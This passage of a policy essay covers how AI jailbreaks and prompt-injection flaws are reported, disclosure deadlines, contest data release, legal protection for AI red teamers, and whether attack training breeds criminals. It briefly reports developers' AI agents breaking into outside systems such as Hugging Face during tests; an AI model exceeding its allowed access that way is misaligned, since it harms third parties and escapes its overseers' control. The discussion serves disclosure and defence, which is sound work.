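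The flaws that companies exclude are also common among reported incidents. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents they examined, but only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports about such content. The incidents came largely from press coverage, which probably over-represents that kind of harm. Still, a customer who noticed the Air Canada chatbot's mistake would have had trouble finding a disclosure programme that accepted reports about it.

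Developers have added reporting channels since Piao and colleagues finished collecting policies in August 2025, but OpenAI's public bounties, including its safety bounty, still exclude most ordinary jailbreaks. The company runs private campaigns on particular harms and may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. Anthropic has a form for security reports and runs bounties that cover its classifiers, the separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In 2024 Anthropic asked people to email other safety problems to a dedicated address.

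A reporting address is useful only if somebody replies. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes its researchers' attempts to report a new type of jailbreak. They wrote to Anthropic's safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and got no meaningful feedback. They then looked up the addresses of individual Anthropic researchers on published papers. One replied and promised to pass a detailed report to the right teams. They also contacted OpenAI through its content-reporting form on 20 May, and it replied within days. This is one team's experience, and another might have had better luck with Anthropic or worse with OpenAI. But testers shouldn't have to search academic papers to find someone who will take their report.

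### One flaw, four forms

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run or proposed by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many AI researchers did not know about the systems, or could not tell which one applied to the flaw they had found.

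A tester who finds a prompt injection that works on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and who wants CERT/CC to coordinate the response, would report it to all four organizations. Longpre and colleagues examined their reporting forms.

| Recipient | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 9 to 20 |
| Google | 8 or 9 | 10 to 12 |
| OpenAI, through the bounty company Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
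| CERT/CC | 13 | 23 to 29 |
| All four | 30 or 31 | 49 to 68 |

The tester would have to fill in at least 30 fields on four forms to report one flaw, entering much of the same information each time. The total may have changed, because Anthropic has since closed the programme behind its form and now sends reporters to its bug bounty. Filling in the fields might take an hour or two, but working out which forms accept the flaw, and under what conditions, could easily take longer.

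Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a tester could write one report and send it to everyone. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual abuse material depicting children. If the tester answers yes to the last question, FLARE-AI stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on such material.

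The other two answers determine which questions come next. Testers must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The tester names the affected models, and FLARE-AI suggests developers, agencies and databases that should know. It then sends the report to the ones the tester chooses, by email or through a direct connection to their systems, in a standard format that their software can read. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so there is no central store of unrepaired flaws for someone to steal. A tester can also download the report and send it personally.

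FLARE-AI's design drew partly on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine of them worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Testers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted detail, so the form has few required fields and many optional ones. Security researchers also tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

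FLARE-AI is an obvious improvement on four separate forms, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Making it easy to send a report to a dozen organisations could also give them too many duplicates to handle, as some of the security researchers warned. The consultations mainly involved North American and European organisations, so a tester who finds a flaw in a Chinese model may get less help.

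*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and many of the same researchers, proposed a permanent centre to coordinate disclosure. As Majumdar and colleagues describe it, the centre would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity, so the tester would not need to know who uses Llama 3.3. The paper also proposed a standard report, rules of conduct for testers and legal protection for those who follow them.

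A centre could follow up with developers who don't answer, which a form can't do. CERT/CC already does this for software and has begun to handle AI cases, so expanding it would probably be quicker than founding a new body. It would need staff who can judge both a chatbot's medical advice and a faulty program.

### How long should a tester keep quiet?

A tester who sends a report to several organisations may break the rules of the first to receive it. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, but its bounty terms forbid them to reveal even that a vulnerability exists to any third party until Anthropic confirms in writing. Read literally, this stops a tester from warning Google about the same flaw or asking CERT/CC for help. OpenAI (2025) asks people who report security vulnerabilities not to share the details while it works on a fix. It aims to acknowledge a report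 within three business days and to agree a publication date once it has a fix or an adequate defence. Neither company's terms include a fixed date after which the tester may publish anyway.

SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that when OpenAI started its first bounty in 2023, the company aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report. Testers still needed OpenAI's permission to publish, whereas Project Zero can publish without permission once its 90-day deadline passes.

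OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds weaknesses in other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) doesn't commit it to fixed dates, and lets it publish without the software maker's consent if the maker doesn't respond, seems unlikely to act or hasn't acted diligently. These exceptions are sensible, and a company that relies on them should be willing to offer them to people who report flaws in its own products.

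The strictest terms apply to biological weapons. OpenAI's private bounty on biology pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to answer every question in a set it should refuse. OpenAI (2026) requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under its predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

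There is a strong case for keeping the prompts and answers secret, possibly forever, because they might help someone make a weapon and very few members of the public could use them to protect themselves. Secrecy about everything else is harder to justify. If a tester reported a universal jailbreak and OpenAI left it working for six months, the public would have good reason to want to know, but a tester under such a broad agreement could not tell them or show the finding to a future employer.

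Companies also have ordinary reasons to want silence, such as avoiding embarrassment. A tester can't easily tell whether a company is asking for more time to protect the public or to protect its reputation, so security researchers came to prefer fixed publication dates.

A fair compromise would apply the deadline only to basic facts. After 90 days, the tester could disclose the general kind of flaw, which product it affected, when the developer learned of it and whether it still worked. The attack itself could stay secret for as long as it remained dangerous. This would give the developer a reason to act while telling criminals little they could use. In some cases even the basic facts might lead an expert straight to the attack, so a coordinator such as CERT/CC could settle disputes over publishing them.

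Companies can relax these terms when partners need to share their findings. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives outside organisations an AI model for finding weaknesses in software, and at first they had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic began allowing them in May 2026 to share findings with regulators, the maintainers of free software and the public, if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Those findings were bugs in ordinary software, which people can patch, so the change doesn't prove that Anthropic would do the same for jailbreaks.

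### Why a write-up is harmless and a jailbreak may not be

After the bakery contest, the player could publish every step because the shop was imaginary and the club could switch the site off on Sunday night. Someone who copied the method would have to find a real shop with the same mistake, which any competent programmer already knows how to prevent.

A published jailbreak may work immediately on a product that millions of people use, and a reader may need only to copy and paste it. This can be true even if the jailbreak comes from a contest that looks like a game. If an organiser builds a pretend email agent on a commercial model, the mailbox and customer list are fake, but the model is the same one that real shops use. A write-up that explains how to fool the model could also show readers how to attack all of those shops.

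Publication still helps defenders whom no tester would think to contact, such as a student improving a small open model, and it lets other researchers check the result. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which presents a public benchmark of jailbreaks, points out that the code for most jailbreaking attacks is already open, so malicious users have it anyway. This justifies republishing old attacks, but not releasing new ones. Developers can also train models to resist known jailbreaks, but testers can send them the attacks privately.

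Some researchers publish only part of what they find. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' guardrails wear down over long conversations, describes the approaches that worked in general terms but withholds the exact prompts, which other researchers can request. Its author did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, reasoning that the approaches were already well known. That was a mistake by Sinha and colleagues' distinction, because the class was known but the particular prompts were new instances that the developers could have used to test their defences. Telling the three companies would have taken little effort and put nobody at risk.

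Leaving out the prompts also protects people less than it used to. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published accounts of jailbreaks into programs that anyone can run. The system lets researchers compare attacks fairly, but its makers acknowledge it may also make misuse easier. If software can rebuild an attack from a general description, researchers have to decide whether to print the prompt and also how much of the method to publish.

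When to publish a flaw depends partly on what the attack can do. A tester who gets an AI film guide to give away an ending can publish the trick the same day. If an attack makes an agent send out private files, the tester should wait until the agent's developer has had time to respond. An attack that helps with a weapon should probably never be published in full.

Contest organisers must make this decision for thousands of attacks at once. The Order of the Overflow endangered nobody when it released all the data from its 2019 final, but an AI contest that did the same could publish thousands of working attacks. If a contest released nothing, outsiders could not check its claims and beginners would have nothing to study. A schedule like this one would avoid both problems.

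| What the organisers release | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of successful attacks | Developers of the affected models and agents | At once |
| Rules, numbers of attempts and success rates | Everyone | When the contest ends |
| General kinds of attack that worked, and what stopped them | Everyone | After about 90 days |
| Full text of attacks that still work | Researchers whose identity and purpose the organisers have checked | On request |
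| Full text of attacks that fail on current models | Everyone | After a retest |
| Anything that could help with a weapon | Developers and the responsible government agency | At once, and never publicly |

Organisers should announce the publication schedule before the contest starts. Sponsors often include the companies whose models are under attack, and it is much easier to agree on publication with them before they have seen the results. Players also need to know whether they can put their work in a portfolio.

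The retest in the fifth row is important because an attack that one developer has blocked may still work on a competitor's model. The retest would also have to include popular open models, and some attacks might never be cleared for publication because old copies of those models stay in use. Organisers could fill part of the resulting gap in teaching material as the bakery club did, by building a target that nobody uses for anything else. If the target were a small model with deliberately weak guardrails and a mailbox of emails from invented customers, players could publish everything, including their failed attempts, provided the organisers first checked that the same attacks fail on real products.

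## What legal protection do AI testers have?

An independent tester who attacks a public AI product in good faith is unlikely to face criminal charges in the United States, but has little protection against a lawsuit and almost none against losing their account. Contest players are much safer because the target's owner has given them permission. AI companies could give outside testers similar permission, but most seem reluctant to.

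### Why contest players are safe

The bakery player read a stranger's order, which could have been a crime if the shop had been real. The player was safe because the university club owned the site, had invited people to attack it and had made up all the customers. The club's invitation would not have covered a player who went on to attack the university's payroll system, because the club had no right to offer that system as a target.

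AI contests can run into this problem by accident. Suppose the club builds a pretend email agent on a commercial model. The club owns the mailbox and can let players attack it, but the model belongs to a developer whose terms may forbid attempts to get past its guardrails. The developer might close the club's account during the contest. Gray Swan's sponsors include several developers, who can agree to the attacks beforehand. A small club should ask the developer for permission first, or run an open model on its own computer after checking the licence.

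### Is it a crime to jailbreak a chatbot?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Congress passed it to outlaw computer break-ins, but courts have disagreed about what it covers. In *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complains that the law gradually became a way to enforce terms of service.

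The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had broken his department's rules by using a police database for an unofficial purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database. By that reasoning, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account probably hasn't broken the CFAA, since the company gave them access, even though it forbade what they did with it. But the Court left open whether a written rule can ever make access unauthorised, and a company could argue that a guardrail is a technical barrier, not just a rule.

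Attacking an agent can be much closer to an ordinary break-in. If a tester sends hidden instructions to a real shopkeeper's email agent and receives the customer list, the tester has taken other people's data without permission. The tester would be much safer opening an account with the same product, connecting it to a mailbox of invented customers and attacking that.

### The Justice Department's promise

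In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must have accessed a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", tried to avoid harming anyone, and used what they learned mainly to make that type of product safer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *DOJ Limits Application of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, notes that the policy also spares some people who only broke terms of service.

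The word "security" in the Justice Department's charging policy is a problem for AI testers. Hijacking an email agent exposes a security flaw, but showing that a hiring chatbot favours men, or that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, may not. HackerOne asked the department in April 2024 to cover this work (*Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, 2024). The company was still seeking clear legal protection eighteen months later, when its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, asked the White House science office to arrange it (Cohen, 2025). In January 2026 she told a reporter that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

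HackerOne sells AI testing, so it has a commercial reason to want the gap in legal protection filled. The gap may also be smaller than it sounds. A person who uses their own account to ask a chatbot about hiring probably hasn't broken the CFAA, and so wouldn't need prosecutors to make an exception. But a tester without a lawyer can't be sure of that, and the doubt probably deters some people.

Even security researchers get only limited protection. EFF pointed out in *DOJ’s New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that the policy does not bind courts and that a later administration could withdraw it. Companies can still sue under the CFAA, and some states have broader hacking laws.

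### Copyright and digital locks

Copyright law can restrict AI testers because software is copyrighted. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, even if no illegal copy is made. A tester who breaks the encryption on a phone app to study the AI model inside it might violate this law.

The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, supporters of AI testing asked for another to cover research into bias and other harmful output. HackerOne (2024) welcomed the Justice Department's support for extending the protection. Senator Mark Warner also backed it. In a letter that Cohen quotes in *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*, he argued that such research was essential to public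 safety.

The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision after receiving the office's advice, refused the exemption in October 2024. The office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption from section 1201 would not solve them. This suggests that copyright law is not the main problem for people who test chatbots by typing prompts. The person studying the phone app is worse off, because the existing exemption may protect them if they are looking for a security weakness, but perhaps not if they are looking for bias. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

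### Losing the account

The most likely penalty for an independent tester is having their account closed, because a company can do that without going to court. The tester then can't check whether the company fixed the flaw they found, and may lose the saved conversations that proved it existed.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models gave outside testers comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged testing. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the promise and urged Congress to create a safe harbour for AI research.

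In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers without elite positions worry about losing their accounts and hurting their chances of a job at the companies whose models they test. That could be a serious obstacle for someone following the bakery player's route into the profession. A chatbot's developer can lock a tester out, whereas a hacker who annoyed Microsoft in the 1990s could keep testing a copy of Windows at home.

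Developers give some outsiders explicit permission to test their systems. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, describes OpenAI's network of outside red teamers, whom the company vets and assigns to projects, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. Members know what they are allowed to test. But because OpenAI chooses both the testers and the projects, the network doesn't protect someone who notices a problem that OpenAI hasn't asked about.

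### HackerOne's safe harbour

In January 2026, HackerOne tried to fill the gap with the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support testers if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work. The promise covers unintended outputs and ways around safety measures as well as conventional security weaknesses, so it includes some research that the Justice Department's policy may leave out.

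A company's promise to protect testers has legal value because computer-misuse law depends on whether access was authorised, so the owner's permission removes much of the case against a tester. In its guide *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne tells companies that they may not withdraw this protection retroactively and should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they are supposed to consult common research practice. The guide names no arbitrator, so a hobbyist could be left arguing with a company's legal department.

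A company can authorise testing only on AI systems it owns or controls. The company that sells the shopkeeper's email agent could authorise attacks on the agent, but it could not stop the developer of the underlying model from banning the tester. GitHub, which hosts software projects, deals with a similar problem in its bug bounty. It won't share even anonymous details of a report with another affected company until that company promises not to take legal action against the researcher.

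Adopting the safe harbour doesn't change which products a company has opened to testing. A company with a badge on its HackerOne page might not allow attacks on its chatbot, so testers also need to read the rest of its rules.

It is unclear who has adopted the promise. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic and General Motors as customers but doesn't say whether they or any other companies have adopted it, and HackerOne does not appear to have published a count. The best available clue is the adoption of its older safe harbour for ordinary security research, which dates from 2022. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the older promise on 171 of the 590 programmes that one researcher's account could see, or 29 per cent. This is weak evidence, because pwnkit is a toolmaker that keeps its data private. The AI version has probably spread less, because companies have to choose it,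 while HackerOne now switches the older promise on by default for new programmes.

### When a tester's own agent breaks in

A tester who uses an AI agent to look for flaws may also worry that the agent might attack the wrong target. This happened to the largest developers in 2026. During tests, their agents broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) doesn't fit accidental hacks by AI agents well. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who helped to develop the Justice Department's policy on researchers, said he would not look to the current CFAA to bring charges over these incidents. Elimu Kajunju,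 a lawyer who specialises in AI, thinks that after several incidents a company can hardly claim not to know what its agents might do.

Kajunju was talking about large companies, but a freelance tester who had read the news could face the same argument. Anyone who uses an agent to test a network should probably block the agent's access to everything else and monitor what it does, however a court would rule.

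The break-ins have also prompted calls for new laws, which could affect independent testers if they are too broad. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) advise legislators to focus on risks the incidents have already demonstrated and to close gaps in existing law, so that AI companies can't take unreasonable risks with other people's security. They think better isolation and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face break-in. In November, McKinney and Python (2026) added in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that developers had not noticed most of the incidents until long afterwards. A law requiring isolation and monitoring for dangerous automated tests would have little effect on a nurse who asks a chatbot about drug doses.

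### State laws aimed at developers

American states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes standard legal protections for security researchers, examined ten state bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour.

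Disclose.io is concerned for people who use AI to test other systems. The bills typically require a developer to plan for catastrophes, and most of the bills count a huge cyberattack involving its model as one. A cautious developer might respond by making the model refuse more requests that look like hacking, including one from a tester who wants help interpreting a scan of a client's network. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and models were already refusing such requests before the bills existed.

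The bills could affect ordinary security testing even though no such test would come near their thresholds. California's law, for example, concerns events that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But a developer can't wait to see how much damage an attack does before restricting the abilities that might cause a catastrophe, and a tester may need the same abilities for a small job.

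Connecticut's wording is the most helpful to testers. The state defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation and that damages data or a system, so a test the owner has approved isn't a cyberattack. But the definition doesn't require a developer to help an authorised tester, and the developer would also need some way to check that the owner had agreed.

### Britain's proposed defence

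In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime, and good intentions are no defence. Campaigners have wanted to change this since at least 2020. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. The King's Speech in May 2026 included reform of the act in a planned National Security Bill, a step the CyberUp Campaign called "a genuine turning point".

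The details of the proposals may disappoint the campaigners. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports them from people who were briefed. The left-hand column below gives their account, and the right-hand column gives a judgement of what each condition would mean for AI testers.

| Reported condition | Likely effect on an AI tester |
|---|---|
| The defence covers only scanning of systems connected to the internet | It probably wouldn't cover jailbreaking a chatbot or hijacking an agent |
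| Researchers must stop as soon as they identify a vulnerability | They couldn't measure how often an attack works |
| Researchers must carry out the tests personally | It is unclear whether they could use an AI agent |
| Researchers must be British and hold accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council | About 300 people would qualify, and a nurse or a student would not |

The accreditation rule would have much the same drawbacks as a licence, and beginners might need legal protection before they could gain the experience to qualify.

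The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so Parliament may eventually consider something broader. In July 2026 a senior police officer said that another part of the planned reform, orders restricting people whom the police consider a cybercrime risk, was due in late 2027 or early 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). The defence for researchers may take about as long.

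### Would a safe harbour protect criminals?

Developers have reason to be cautious about all these protections. If a developer catches someone using a chatbot to write password-stealing software, that person could claim to be a researcher. The Record reports that the British government has a similar fear about a broad legal defence.

The usual reply is that a safe harbour can protect people based on what they do, whatever they call themselves. Testers might have to use only their own accounts and invented data, stop once they have enough evidence, report the flaw and never demand money for silence. HackerOne's safe harbour, for instance, excludes extortion. A thief who had used the software on real victims would fail these conditions, whatever their excuse. British security companies also argue that Germany, France and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no difficulty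 in prosecuting cybercriminals. This is somewhat reassuring, but the lack of reported problems is weak evidence that no criminals have escaped prosecution.

Making protection depend on a tester's conduct works well in a lawsuit, because by then a court can see whether the person reported the flaw or used it to steal. It works less well for deciding whether to close an account. When a user first gets the chatbot to write the software, the developer can't tell which the user will do, and can't reasonably be expected to keep the account open.

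The two kinds of protection could therefore have different rules. A developer could promise not to sue anyone who meets the conditions, but keep the right to suspend an account immediately. It would then restore the account within, say, ten working days if the tester provided their notes and a report. Testers could avoid the interruption by registering a project beforehand. For dangerous biology, a promise to behave well afterwards is not enough because the harmful answer may already have leaked, so developers vet people before letting them test restricted models.

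## Does training AI red teamers also train attackers?

Training people to attack AI systems will almost certainly help a few of them do harm. In contests where the models keep their guardrails and the targets are simulated, the extra harm is probably small, because people who want to misuse a chatbot can learn how on their own. The danger is much greater in tests that involve biological weapons, or models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Those tests should be open only to a small number of trusted people.

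### What to compare

Training AI red teamers increases harm overall if the harm it leads them to do exceeds the harm their testing prevents. This excludes harm they would have done without the training. For example, a former hacking contest player who is now in prison might have broken the law anyway.

A training programme can reduce the number of offenders and still increase the total harm, because those who still offend are more skilled. Suppose a programme trains 1,000 young people, 20 of whom would otherwise have broken into something and done $10,000 of damage each, or $200,000 in all. The programme steers ten of the 20 away from offending. The other ten use what they learned to do $50,000 of damage each, or $500,000 in all, which is $300,000 more than without the programme.

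Now suppose 100 of the trainees become testers, and each prevents $10,000 of losses that nobody else would have prevented. They prevent $1 million altogether, so the programme is worth having. In general,

net benefit = T × g − (N₁ × h₁ − N₀ × h₀),

where T is the number of testers, g is the harm each one prevents, N₁ is the number of offenders with the training and h₁ is the average harm each does. N₀ and h₀ are the same two figures without the training. If each tester prevented only $2,000 of losses, the programme would do $100,000 more harm than good.

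For ordinary hacking, researchers have measured part of N₁, the offences that police could prove. Nobody seems to have measured N₀ in a comparable group of people, or how training changes the damage each offender does. For AI red teaming, nobody seems to have measured any of these.

### How young people drift into cybercrime

The best-known evidence comes from *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), a report by Britain's National Crime Agency based on interviews with offenders and people on the edge of offending. The agency acknowledged that the number of interviews was small. In 2015, the average age of suspects in its cybercrime investigations was 17, compared with 37 in drugs cases and 39 in economic crime cases, according to Professional Security.

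Few young cybercriminals seem to have started with formal training. The BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* describes how many began on websites about cheating at games or modifying them, then picked up free, easy-to-use attack tools. Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* reports that they mostly wanted to complete a challenge and impress their peers, and that money was often not the main attraction. One who was jailed for computer misuse and fraud said hacking "made me popular".

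The National Crime Agency looked again five years later, in *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), and found much the same pattern. In a typical case, somebody hires a service to knock a young gamer offline by flooding their connection with traffic (a denial-of-service attack). The victim finds out how it works and hires the same service to take revenge. Some of these children don't know this is a crime.

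Minor computer crime is common among children. In an undated survey by the National Crime Agency, 20 per cent of children aged 10 to 16 broke the Computer Misuse Act, as did 25 per cent of those who played games. Very few of these offenders can have taken a hacking course, which means that many offend without training.

The 2022 assessment followed up 67 young people involved in denial-of-service incidents and found that only eight went on to more serious offences. The agency thinks growing skill, curiosity and friends who were doing the same thing drew them in. A contest offers a challenge, a reputation and friends without requiring a victim, so it could plausibly replace the crime, but it also builds the skill that the agency thinks helped draw them in.

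### Do contests keep people out of trouble?

British police refer people at risk of cybercrime to a programme called Cyber Prevent. Officers assess each person and may involve their family or school, teach them the law, or steer them towards courses, competitions and jobs. Some have received free access to Immersive Labs, a site for practising security skills, and the agency behind the programme has promoted a contest called the CyberLand Challenge. The agency judges that both are likely to divert some people from crime. Its evidence for the contest is a survey after the December 2020 event, in which the vast majority of respondents said they understood the Computer Misuse Act better. That is a good result for teaching the law, but it doesn't show that the contest diverted anyone from crime.

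The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) draws on police records for 1,041 people referred to the programme between December 2017 and April 2025, of whom 842 were under 18. Six of them (0.58 per cent) had a proven computer misuse offence after their referral, and 144 (13.8 per cent) had a proven offence of any kind.

The agency's headline finding is that participants reoffended in cybercrime at about half the benchmark rate of 1.14 per cent. This finding is much weaker than it sounds, partly because the benchmark comes from a study that asked ordinary teenagers about their own behaviour, while the agency counted only offences that police had proved. The agency calls the benchmark conservative because people already known to the police usually offend more than the general public. But teenagers can also admit in a survey to offences the police never discover, which makes the programme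 look better than it is. Only six participants reoffended, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent, a range that includes the benchmark.

The figures for all crime involve more people, and the gap is larger. The agency compares its 13.8 per cent reoffending rate with 29 per cent, an average of the national rates for adults and juveniles. But people referred for knocking a rival gamer offline may be less serious offenders than those in the national figures. The agency makes no causal claim and says it had no comparison group. In some early cases, it also assumed without confirmation that someone had delivered the help.

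The evaluation also cannot separate the effect of contests from that of everything else the programme offers. If police had more referrals than they could handle at once, they could choose who went first by lottery and use those still waiting as the missing comparison group. They could also vary the help, giving some people a place in a contest and others only a talk about the law.

People who hack for money may not respond to a contest, because a scoreboard offers them little. Of the fifteen participants who had previously committed fraud for gain, 40 per cent reoffended, compared with 13.4 per cent of the other participants. Fifteen people are too few to prove anything, but officers running the programme also report that people who hack for money need a different approach.

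There is even less evidence about teaching ethics in hacking courses. No published study seems to have followed students for years to see whether those who had ethics lessons committed fewer crimes. Such lessons probably help people who would otherwise break the law unknowingly, such as a child who thinks paying for an attack is part of the game, but they can do much less to deter people who already know the law.

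### When professionals turn to crime

Two American cases from 2025 involved people of that kind. In December, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin pleaded guilty over a series of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Goldberg had managed responses to such attacks for a security company, and Martin had negotiated ransoms for victims. According to the US Justice Department, they and a third man got about $1.2 million from one victim using software from a criminal group called ALPHV BlackCat. The department said the group took 20 per cent of the proceeds.

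Two months earlier, Peter Williams had pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from the American defence contractor where he was a general manager. The Justice Department said he took at least eight components of hacking tools, which the company sold only to the US government and chosen allies, and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency.

These cases show that security experience doesn't make people honest, but not how often security professionals turn to crime. The field employs a great many people, only the cases investigators solve reach court, and the press gives more coverage to a defendant who worked as a ransomware negotiator than to one who was unemployed.

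Attack training also seems to have contributed less to these crimes than the jobs did. Goldberg and Martin got their ransomware from someone else, and Williams sold tools that his employer already owned. Their jobs had taught them what victims would pay or given them access to valuable secrets. Similarly, the National Crime Agency's view in its 2022 assessment is that people who drift into cybercrime through their jobs are mostly opportunists using access and skills they acquired at work, and that few take the job to commit crimes.

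If that is right, a company that employs AI testers should worry more about the unpublished findings they could take with them than about what they learned in a contest. A tester who discovers a new way to hijack an email agent has something a criminal might buy. The company could record who opens each finding, limit how many findings one person can see, and fix the flaw quickly, which would also make the finding worth little to a buyer.

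### China's contests

People can also use a contest's results to do harm, even if none of its players become criminals. China is the clearest example. By the mid-2010s, its hackers were among the best in the world. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) reports that their share of the prize money at Pwn2Own, a contest in which players attack real products, rose from 13 per cent in 2014 to a peak of 79 per cent. The makers of those products learned about the weaknesses and could repair them.

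In 2018 the Chinese government changed who benefited from such contests by stopping its security researchers from entering them abroad. Cary and Benincasa (2024), in *Capture the (red) flag*, describe the official notice, which required hackers to apply to the police ministry before travelling to a competition and to disclose weaknesses found at contests to "public security and other relevant departments". It also encouraged ministries to promote contests at home and banned high prizes, though the biggest domestic contest ignored the ban. Chinese teams have continued to play in DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest, probably because its weaknesses are planted for the contest and so are useless for espionage.

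A second rule, in effect since September 2021, requires Chinese technology companies to report any previously unknown weakness to the government within two days of discovering it. The custom in the rest of the profession is to tell the product's maker first. Soon after the rule took effect, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed that custom and reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast amount of software, to the people who maintain it. The industry ministry suspended its information-sharing arrangement with the company because the authorities had not been told first.

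### Did a contest exploit help with surveillance?

The new domestic contest was the Tianfu Cup, which began in Chengdu in November 2018. Zhao Qixun, a researcher at the security company Qihoo 360, won $200,000 there for an attack he called Chaos, which could take over an iPhone. Apple released a fix in January 2019. Between the contest and the fix, somebody used Chaos to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government has subjected to mass surveillance.

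Google published an analysis of the campaign in August 2019, and Apple confirmed the following month that the targets were Uyghurs. Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits* (2021) relayed a report that the US government had also connected the contest to the attacks. The attacks began immediately after Zhao's win. An earlier explanation, that an unnamed attacker had found the same weakness independently, is possible but would require a remarkable coincidence.

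Other evidence suggests that the Tianfu Cup regularly supplied the state with software flaws. In 2021, attackers were using a flaw in Microsoft's email server software within three days of its appearance at the contest. In 2024, somebody leaked internal files from i-SOON, a company that spied for the Chinese government under contract. Benincasa quotes chat messages in which i-SOON staff discuss contest exploits reaching the security authorities in Jiangsu province, and say that the ministry hands them over every year. Staff gossip at a contractor doesn't prove official policy, but it fits the timing of both attacks.

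Zhao may not have known who would use his discovery. Benincasa divides China's hackers into contest winners and the contractors who carry out the spying, who mostly don't enter contests. There is usually no clear evidence connecting the winners with state operations, and some seem to have strong scruples. When a well-known hacker, He Qidan, reportedly lost his job at an online shopping company for refusing to take part in illegal activity, leading members of the profession publicly took his side. Teaching ethics to such people would not have protected the Uyghurs, because the government passes on the weaknesses that the winners find.

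The same researchers also protect Western customers. Chinese entities sent Microsoft's bounty programme an average of 18 reports a month between 2017 and 2020, and 22 a month in the three years from 2021. Benincasa thinks they probably report to both the government and the manufacturer. If so, most of the harm occurs after the government learns about a weakness and before users install the fix. A rule requiring researchers to tell the manufacturer first would shorten that period without reducing the number of hackers trained.

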